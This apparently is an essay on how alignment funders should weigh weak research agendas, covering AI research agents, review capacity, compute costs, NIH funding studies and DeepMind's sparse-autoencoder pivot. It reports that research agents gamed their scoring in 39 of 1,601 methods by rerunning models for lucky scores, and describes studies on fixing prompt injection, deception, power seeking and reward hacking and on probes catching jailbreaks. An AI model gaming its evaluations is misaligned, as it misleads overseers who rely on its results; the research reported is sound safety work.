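If the senior researcher moves to the strong agenda, she can supervise four of the juniors who are waiting. The strong agenda gains five results a year, and the weak one loses 1.5 even if all four of her old juniors produce nothing. Leaving her where she is therefore means 3.5 fewer results a year. The move increases total output as long as her new group produces more than 30% of its expected output.

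Suppose instead that only one of her juniors moves. Every supervised place on the strong agenda would be filled anyway, so the junior takes a place that someone on the waiting list would have had. If she would produce one result a year there and the other person 0.9, the strong agenda gains 0.1. The weak agenda loses the 0.3 she used to produce, unless another junior takes her old place. Her move therefore changes the field's output by between -0.2 and +0.1 results a year, so the field loses almost nothing if she stays on the weak agenda.

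The extreme case is a junior researcher whom no one else would hire. She would produce nothing for alignment if the grant ended, so funding her to work on a weak topic takes her stipend, about $92,000 a year at the rate MATS pays on its extension, and some of her supervisor's time, which can be the larger loss. If the supervisor works on the strong agenda and lets her pursue the weak topic, a place that could have produced one result produces 0.3.

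So if the funder's three grantees are one senior researcher and two juniors, moving the senior researcher produces nearly all the gain, and moving only the juniors produces little or none.

The numbers would change if supervision turns juniors into mentors. Suppose that after four years one of the four juniors on the weak agenda can lead a group, which then produces five results a year on a strong agenda. The weak agenda produces 14 fewer results than the strong one over those four years, and her group would make up the difference in about three more. This favours the weak agenda only if the strong one would have trained fewer mentors. A funder choosing between two agendas for newcomers should therefore also ask which supervisor is better at teaching people to work independently.

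## Experiments with AI research agents as substitutes for researchers

If AI takes over much of the day-to-day experimental work, as the employers MATS interviewed expected, the field might lose less when a researcher works on a weak agenda. An AI research agent is a language model that carries out a project in many steps, such as searching the literature, writing code and running experiments. Several teams compared agents with human researchers in 2026.

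*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* starts from the opportunity cost of researcher time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far too few people to pursue all their exciting research directions, so every hour spent on a well-specified problem is taken from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". They want agents to do the well-specified work.

### Problems with a score

Wen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five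 days. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents' best method also worked on maths (0.94) and less well on code (0.47). But the researchers found no significant improvement when they tried one of the top methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the problem is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

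Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure:

| Alignment failure | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
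| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
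| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives a score of 40%. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

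The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

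Anthropic and Chen et al. both decline to call this a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it too high. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurements had a standard error of 5 points, the top one would look about 13 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A single trial run might have shown the researchers what was wrong.

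The headline figures for deception also make the difference between agents and humans look larger than it is. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. It also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which puts the best human proposal between 60% and 70%.

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, not counting GPUs. The 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas did about as well as the 30 in which agents chose their own direction. Ideas for fixing a well-measured failure therefore no longer seem scarce. Spending two years devising such fixes by hand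 may now be a poor use of a researcher's time, even if the failure matters a great deal, because one more person adds little to what agents can do.

The agents still depended on earlier human work, since 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique. They also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by re-running the same model hoping for a lucky score. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases, though the monitor that looked for them was also an AI model. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

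### Problems without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data have changed in ways that make a model unreliable. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and time on GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

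Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had outscored the 28 researchers. They did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews, debugging and hundreds of experiments. The authors were impressed by some of this work and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or hand-picked data and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped.

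Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. The NeurIPS authors had spent months on their questions, while the 28 researchers in Chen and colleagues' study had eight hours. This higher human standard probably explains some of the difference between the two results.

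Newer models may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that almost all tests of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On one test of scientific work, Opus 4.8 scored 10%, Fable 5.1 scored 53% and Astra 65%, though the last two figures come from the developers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with stronger models.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six models, including Astra and Fable 5.1, on research taste. Each model read recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper, forecast the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 proposals, and AI judges rated 194 of them as sound, valuable and new. A single agent produced about 13 of these per $100.

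The agents were worse at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. The judges were also AI models, and two of them were among the six being tested, so human experts might disagree with their ratings and favourites.

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for AI agents' lack of research taste. That is plausible when an automatic score can identify the best result. But if a senior researcher has to read each result to decide whether it means anything, the agents' poor ranking uses up that researcher's already scarce time.

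### Who checks the results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how much direction agents need in practice. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

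An AI classifier produced the intervention figure, which counts interventions and not the time they took. In an eight-hour day, one person can direct 32 six-hour tasks if each needs 15 minutes of their attention, but only four if each needs two hours.

We have better evidence on checking from ordinary software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of code changes they completed, with the help of AI. In records on 802 developers, output per active developer had risen 2.09-fold by April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so total changes rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

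| Share of code changes | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of changes that received written comments rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that received none rose fourfold. Each person was doing about as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the extra output was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

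The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure would miss slower damage. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. An alignment team has more reason to worry, because a software company often learns about a bad change when something breaks, while a mistaken belief that a training method makes models honest might go unnoticed for years. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that people will keep making most of these judgements in the early stages of automation, including whether a result holds outside the experiment and whether a model has improved or merely learned to pass the test.

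*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects and found that human review generally declined as signs of AI-written code increased. Reviewers also commented less on code without those signs, so the cause may be a general shortage of attention. AI reviewers may not solve this. A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up, though overloaded developers may be more likely to use it.

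### What automation does to the cost of a weak bet

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project takes one person a working year of 2,000 hours. The researcher spends 400 hours on judgement, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, and 1,600 on execution. If a project produces three results on a strong agenda and one on a weak agenda, the field gets two fewer results a year for each researcher who works on the weak agenda instead of the strong one.

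If agents do the execution, and an agent-hour replaces a human hour and costs $22, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, each project needs about $35,000 of agent time and one person can direct five projects a year. That person could produce 15 results a year on the strong agenda or five on the weak one. If they work full time on the weak agenda, the field loses ten results a year, rather than the two it would lose without agents.

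The funder could instead keep a single weak project going, which would take a fifth of the person's time. The cost then depends on how much judgement the weak project needs:

| Hours of judgement for the weak project | Strong results given up | Net effect of keeping it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| 400 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 133 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.3 | +0.7 |

If the weak project takes 400 hours, the field gives up two results by keeping it, as it did before agents. Agents help with execution on the strong agenda just as much as on the weak one, so the field gives up less only if the weak project needs less judgement than a strong one. If it takes 40 hours, it is no longer a poor choice, provided the funder can spare the $35,000. The example assumes the strong agenda has enough good questions for five projects per person.

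Agendas should therefore be compared by what they produce per hour of researchers' judgement. An agenda with trustworthy benchmarks, like those for Chen and colleagues' ten failures, might need only a few hours of supervision a week. Work on finding the right concepts probably needs more, because someone has to read everything the agents produce and decide whether it makes sense. Benchmarks also take judgement to build, and Wen and colleagues expect designing them to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

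Among the funder's three grantees, automation raises the value of the senior researcher's time and lowers the value of the juniors' work on routine experiments. The funder might pay the senior researcher to spend one day a week directing agents on the doubtful agenda and the rest of the week on a stronger one. The juniors would then have fewer ordinary projects to learn from, which could leave the field with fewer senior researchers later.

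### Computing power as a third limit

The planner's model had two limits, people and money, and treated computing as something money buys. If she can't get more computing at any price, it needs a shadow price of its own, ν (nu). An extra researcher whose project uses k GPU-hours, at p dollars each, then has to add

λ + (w + pk)μ + kν

to be worth employing. When anyone can buy as many GPU-hours as they like, ν is zero and only the cost in dollars remains.

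That cost can already match a salary. OpenAI reports that its median researcher, ranked by agent usage, uses more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000, within the salary range FAR.AI advertised. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses over $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI itself pays less, but an outside organisation would have to pay roughly these prices.

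The cost also depends on how long each experiment takes. Chen and colleagues' 150 attempts at 30 minutes each come to 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at $3 per GPU-hour. They expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each attempt needed eight GPUs for a day, 150 attempts would take 28,800 GPU-hours and cost about $86,000. An agenda with slow experiments could therefore be a poor investment mainly because of its computing costs.

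Computing power is at least easy to reassign. In August, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons, and the GPU time used by models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed time. If a funder ends a weak research agenda, someone else can use its GPUs within days, but its researchers may need months to become useful elsewhere.

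Access to the best models is harder to buy. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Independent alignment researchers may face similar restrictions however large their grants are. An agenda that looks weak for them could therefore be reasonable for a company's internal team with full access.

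## Natural experiments in other sciences: what money does to researchers' pay, numbers and topics

Funders can reassign GPUs within days, but the argument about weak bets depends on how people respond when money or topics change. Nobody seems to have used a control group to measure that response in alignment. Donors expect to more than triple their giving to AI safety in 2026. If pay and headcount then rise, the cause may be the new money or growing commercial demand for AI researchers, and there is no second alignment field with a flat budget for comparison.

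Economists have found better evidence in older sciences by studying natural experiments. These are events that change conditions for some researchers and not others, for reasons unrelated to how good the researchers are. A grant budget may run out between two equally good applicants, or a country may collapse and its mathematicians emigrate. Studies of such events help estimate the supply elasticity and the cost of getting someone to change topic, both of which the planner's model left open.

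### Where extra research money goes

Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the number of scientists hardly responds to pay, extra money mostly raises the pay of existing scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. He found that federal research spending raises scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related specialities such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a column about the study, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This makes it more likely that the spending caused the raises, since a general boom in engineering would have raised pay in those fields too.

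Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high, because part of the measured increase in research is higher pay for people who would have done research anyway.

We can turn that range into a rough supply elasticity. Suppose an employer wants 1% more researchers, and 1% more of everything they use. Pay has to rise by 1/e percent, where e is the elasticity. If salaries make up a share s of all spending, the raises add another s/e percent to the bill. Anyone who treats the whole increase in spending as extra research then overstates the gain by a fraction s/e. Assuming that higher pay explains all of Goolsbee's 30% to 50%, we get:

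| Salaries as a share of spending | Overstatement | Implied elasticity | Cost of one more researcher on $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 30% | 3.3 | $390,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.0 | $450,000 |
| 60% | 30% | 2.0 | $450,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | $550,000 |

The last column uses the earlier hiring-cost formula, w(1 + 1/e). Weak bets use up more value in researcher time than in salary only if e is below 1, because the extra cost w/e is then larger than the salary w. On these figures, e for American scientists as a whole is above 1, though not by much in the bottom row. Goolsbee calls their supply "quite inelastic", which usually means an elasticity below 1, so my assumptions may overstate e. Still, all four rows are far above the 0.2 implied by one manager's guess in the 2017 survey.

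More funding for alignment could mainly add researchers or mainly raise their pay. The field is tiny compared with the market for machine learning researchers, so a modest raise might attract many people from outside. Modest pay probably already attracts enough newcomers, since MATS cut its stipend and then turned away most of its applicants. But a senior researcher who can run a group takes years to train. Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that higher education limits how far the supply of scientists responds to subsidies. In alignment, the equivalent limit would be mentors' time. A large increase in funding might therefore bring in more junior researchers while mostly raising the pay of existing senior researchers.

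The raises also affect employers who get none of the money. In Goolsbee's example, a computer manufacturer has to pay its electrical engineers more because the government is bidding for them too. A small alignment non-profit could face the same problem if a large funder pays generous salaries elsewhere in the field. AI companies put similar pressure on it, whatever their motives. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American firms from 1929 to 2020, argues that established companies sometimes recruit researchers to raise wage costs for potential rivals, and that this works best when higher pay does little to increase the supply of researchers.

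Extra research money is not necessarily wasted. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found that increases in non-defence research budgets at five US agencies raised innovation and business productivity in the long run. Goolsbee found the largest pay effects in fields close to defence, so both results could be right.

But if raises absorb part of any new money, using the existing money better becomes more attractive. The potential gain is hard to estimate. In the October 2025 version of *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham argue that judging how efficient science is requires knowing how marginal returns differ between researchers. Those differences have been hard to estimate, partly because there is no good way to count units of knowledge. The paper proposes a method for estimating producers' beliefs about productivity.

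### A budget that doubled in five years

In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress pressed for doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, over ten years, which takes growth of about 7% a year. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five years, which takes about 15% a year. The Bush administration completed the increase in 2003 and then kept the budget roughly flat in dollars, so inflation reduced what it could buy.

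Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget between 1998 and 2003, and the slowdown that followed, created "substantial adjustment problems" in the market for research. The money also failed to fix long-standing problems with scientific careers, which they thought would deter many young people from entering science.

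A flat budget at twice the old level sounds comfortable, but grants that run for several years make it painful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every grant lasts four years and costs one unit a year, and that a budget of 100 units supports 25 new grants a year. The budget then doubles over five years at a steady rate and stops growing:

| Year | Budget | Already committed | New grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
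| Before the surge | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
| 5 | 200 | 134 | 66 |
| 6 | 200 | 158 | 42 |

New grants fall by more than a third in the first year that the budget stays flat. Meanwhile, the people who trained during the surge are starting to apply for their own grants.

Freeman and Van Reenen also write that researchers submit more proposals when an agency offers more and larger grants, and that when it cuts the number of awards, they make multiple submissions in the short run, which strains the reviewers. A rise in applications is therefore a poor sign of how many good researchers a field has.

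The longer trend was bad for young scientists. IFP, an American think tank, reports that the average age of the NIH's principal investigators, the scientists who lead its grants, rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants*, an interview with a former head of the agency's external funding, reports that researchers now get their first independent award only in their mid-40s. The NIH once funded 60% of applications and now funds about 10%. We can't blame the doubling for a trend that began long before it, but the average age was still 51 five years after the doubling ended.

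AI safety funding is growing faster than the NIH budget did, and it depends heavily on a single funder. If giving levels off in 2028, people who joined during the surge would be looking for their second grant just as new grants became scarce. Alignment grants may be shorter than the four years in my example, which would make the drop in new grants smaller but leave each person less time to prepare for it. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady growth, with bridge funding to support researchers through sudden changes.

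They also argue that a grant pays for both new knowledge and the researcher's own skills. Someone with 20 years of work ahead will use those skills for longer than someone near retirement, so agencies should prefer the younger of two equally competent applicants. For the funder with three grantees, this means that two more years on a weak agenda are not a complete loss if her juniors learn things they can use later. The argument relies on long careers, so someone who expects AI agents to do most research within five years should give it much less weight.

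### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

The most direct evidence on moving researchers between topics comes from Myers's study of the NIH. The agency mostly funds whatever projects scientists propose, but it also issues targeted calls that each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Some scientists already work close to a call's topic, and others would have to change topic to apply.

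To measure how big a change each call required, Myers used an algorithm that compares the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications. The similarity of two documents a and b is

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), with w(j, x) = c(j, x) / √f(j)

The sum runs over all topics j. The number c reflects how prominently topic j features in a document, and f is how common the topic is in the whole literature. Two documents are therefore more alike when they share rare topics. If one document in ten mentions viruses and one in a thousand mentions dengue, dengue as a shared topic counts 100 times as much as viruses would at the same prominence.

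Myers then looked at who applied. In his model, each scientist weighs the money on offer, the likely number of competitors and the difficulty of moving away from past work. The calls differed in how much money they offered and how close they were to each scientist's work, so he could infer from the applications how much money makes up for a given distance.

Whether scientists applied for a funding call depended far more on how similar it was to their own work than on how much money it offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on a scientist's chance of applying that being at the 80th percentile did.

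The online appendix to the published article estimates that it takes a fourfold increase in expected grant funding to get researchers to move one standard deviation further from their past work. The 2018 draft gave the same ratio and described it as an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year.

One standard deviation is a small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. An average next project would be testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in monkeys, while a project one standard deviation closer to the team's past work would be something like a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys. He estimates that the team would need four times the funding to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue trial. For a 30% change in direction, which scientists make quite often, they would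 expect roughly $4 million, far more than any common NIH grant provides.

That is what it costs to get people to apply. To find out what the grants achieved, Myers needed to compare winners with similar losers, and the structure of the NIH made this possible. Panels of scientists score applications by research area, but the money comes from institutes that each cover certain diseases and have their own budgets. Of two proposals with equally good scores, one could be funded and the other rejected because it went to an institute with less to spend, so winning was partly a matter of luck.

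Winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, about as long as many NIH grants last, so scientists may have gone back to their old interests when the money ran out. This is discouraging for a government that wants a permanent new field, but it matters less to an alignment funder who mainly cares about the next five years.

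As for productivity, the 2018 draft found that directed and undirected research had quite similar costs and benefits. The published version is more favourable to directed research, because targeted grants may attract more productive scientists. I wouldn't rely heavily on a conclusion that changed between versions. It also describes people who chose to change topics, and a researcher who has to change because her agenda closed may do worse.

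Researchers probably also do worse work the further they move from what they did before. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured this distance across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new work declines steeply as it grows. Most of these moves were ordinary changes of direction, which people presumably made because they expected them to go well.

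However, estimates from the NIH calls may overstate the price of moving someone to a stronger agenda. NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps, meaning areas where the agency had no active grants. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said that the institute used them partly to open up neglected fields. Scientists may have neglected some of these areas because they found them unappealing, and would then want more money to enter them. People may already be keen to join a strong alignment agenda.

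Funders could also change the terms of a grant. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Few alignment researchers have comparable job security, so a three-year grant might not be enough to persuade them to risk working on an unfamiliar topic.

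Myers notes that hardly any major funder pays scientists just to retrain or refocus a laboratory, because grants almost always require new research. An alignment funder could do this fairly cheaply, for example by paying a researcher's salary for six months while she learns the methods of a stronger agenda.

### Mathematicians who moved without a grant

Researchers sometimes change topics without being paid to. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated to the United States. They were concentrated in particular fields, so some American mathematicians suddenly had many new competitors and others had few. Borjas and Doran (2015) found in *Cognitive Mobility* that Americans moved away from the fields that received many émigrés.

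Americans moved away from the newcomers' fields. If working near the newcomers had mainly helped people by giving them new ideas, Americans should have moved towards those fields. Borjas and Doran instead point to diminishing returns within specific research areas, which the planner's model also assumes when it lets marginal products fall as an agenda grows.

The square-root example shows how this might work in alignment. If 20 newcomers join the weak agenda at the 90/10 split, where nobody gains by moving, each person there would get 0.18 results, against 0.32 on the strong one. If people lose nothing by moving, 18 people on the weak agenda would then switch to the strong one without any action by a funder. This would restore the nine-to-one split, with 108 people on the strong agenda and 12 on the weak.

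A newly trained fellow puts less pressure on established researchers than an accomplished Soviet mathematician did. Mathematicians can also change fields more easily than laboratory scientists, because they have no laboratory to leave behind. Myers says that individual pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost over $100,000. He treats preferences and habits of thought as a separate obstacle to switching, which mathematicians also face.

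Social barriers also keep people out of a topic. Myers describes research by Pierre Azoulay and others which found that scientists from neighbouring fields moved in after a competitor or gatekeeper died prematurely. In a field as small as alignment, a few people decide who gets mentored and funded on each agenda. An invitation from one of them might do more than a larger grant to get a researcher to change topics.

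### Do these results carry over to alignment?

Suppose that alignment researchers were as attached to their topics as NIH scientists, and that the funder's three grantees each cost $300,000 a year. A fourfold offer would cost an extra $900,000 a year for each of them. In the earlier example, moving raises a researcher's output from one result a year to three, so each extra result costs $450,000. The funder could instead hire new people for the stronger agenda, who produce three results a year at a cost of w(1 + 1/e) each:

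| Option | Cost of one extra result |
| --- | --- |
| Pay a grantee to move, full productivity retained | $450,000 |
| Pay a grantee to move, 60% retained | $1.1 million |
| Hire a new researcher, elasticity 2 | $150,000 |
| Hire a new researcher, elasticity 1.2 | $180,000 |
| Hire a new researcher, elasticity 0.2 | $600,000 |

Even if movers lose no productivity, paying people to switch is cheaper than hiring only if the elasticity is below about 0.3. At every elasticity in the table based on Goolsbee's range, the funder should leave the three where they are, or let their grants end, and spend the money on new staff.

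But Myers estimated how much money it takes to attract scientists who could carry on as before. Someone who ignored a call on opioid abuse could still apply for an ordinary grant on their own topic. If the only funder of a small alignment agenda stops paying for it, its researchers don't have that choice. They might accept work on another agenda at the same salary, or they might just as easily take a job building commercial AI products. For these researchers, the relevant amount is what would keep them in alignment, which may be much less than a fourfold rise in funding. Researchers with another funder are in a position closer to that of the NIH scientists.

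There are other reasons to expect alignment researchers to lose less by switching agendas. Much of their work runs on rented computers and widely available models, so they leave little equipment behind. Agendas share programming tools and methods of training and testing models. Projects often last months, so people have more natural points at which to stop. Because the field is young, few of its members have spent decades on one problem. This last advantage may be small, since Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* reports that the penalty appears at every stage of a career, "including very early".

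These points apply best to moves between empirical agendas. A researcher who moves from interpretability to control keeps most of her tools, and the change may be no larger than switching from dengue to the monkey relative of HIV. Moving from mathematics on the learning-theoretic agenda to experiments on language models would be a much larger change. About three people work on that agenda, and they are the kind of group a funder might consider closing.

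Alignment researchers' convictions could make it more expensive to get them to change topics. A virologist may find dengue more interesting than HIV without believing that work on HIV is useless, but many alignment researchers chose an agenda because they think it addresses the real danger and others don't. Charbel-Raphaël's and Wentworth's essays show how sharply researchers can disagree about this. Someone who already accepts lower pay for the work may refuse to work on something she considers pointless, even for a great deal of money. On the other hand, a researcher who mainly wants to reduce the risk might switch without extra pay if an argument persuaded her, and no NIH call tried to persuade researchers that way.

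Expectations about AI also affect whether retraining is worthwhile. Six months of retraining takes 5% of the time available to someone who plans for ten more years of useful work, and 17% for someone who plans for three. One researcher could therefore accept an offer that an equally flexible colleague declines.

A group of alignment funders could measure much of this by copying Myers's design. They would issue targeted calls for the agendas they consider strongest, score every application, and follow the applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a few years. A fund as small as the Corrigibility Research Fund would have too few near-misses on its own, but five or six funds together might have several dozen over two years. If the applicants who narrowly lost ended up working on the same topics as the winners, the grants wouldn't have caused the winners to choose those topics, and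 funders could save the money.

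## Case histories: where people went when alignment agendas closed

A few alignment agendas have already ended, so we can follow some of the people who worked on them instead of guessing from the behaviour of biomedical scientists. Four organisations changed course between 2022 and 2025:

| Organisation | What ended | People involved | What happened to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Most research on sparse autoencoders | 7 or 8 authors on the team's reports | Stayed together and changed topic |
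| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Technical alignment research | About 10 FTEs | Mostly left, some to work independently |
| OpenAI | The Superalignment team | 12 authors on its best-known paper | Split between OpenAI, Anthropic and other places |
| Redwood Research | Early projects on adversarial training and interpretability | About 10 FTEs in 2025 | The organisation moved to control |

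The two FTE figures are McAleese's rough guesses, and the author counts are only a stand-in for team size.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild that list from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could name. They tracked progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the list using a given number of features.

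DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. The team could improve the accuracy score, but nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be before it was useful.

So the team chose a practical task and compared the method with a cheap alternative. The task was to tell whether a user wanted help with something harmful, even when the wording disguised it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. The test had three steps:

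1. They collected 4,046 training prompts, some harmful and some harmless. They disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks. They also made some alarming ones harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained.
2. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. They then trained rival classifiers that could use only one or a few sparse autoencoder features.
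3. They tested all of them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

The researchers expected classifiers that used only a few meaningful autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, because they have less room to pick up accidents in the training data. The linear probe did much better. On the new prompts, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single feature could fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

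Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which had lost information the task needed. On the new prompts, this probe's score fell by about 0.05, so it would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about one time in 20, compared with less than one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to sparse autoencoders. While inspecting the autoencoders' features, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions, and correcting the data helped the linear probe too.

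The team wrote that it would not have changed direction on this result alone, but other groups had found weak results on other tasks around the same time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, however, so the two results are not fully independent. Later evidence has mostly supported the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good accuracy score was weak evidence that the features were real.

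The team only lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them as a tool, mainly for finding things nobody had thought to look for. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Nine months later, in December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open models (Google DeepMind, 2025).

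### What the team did next

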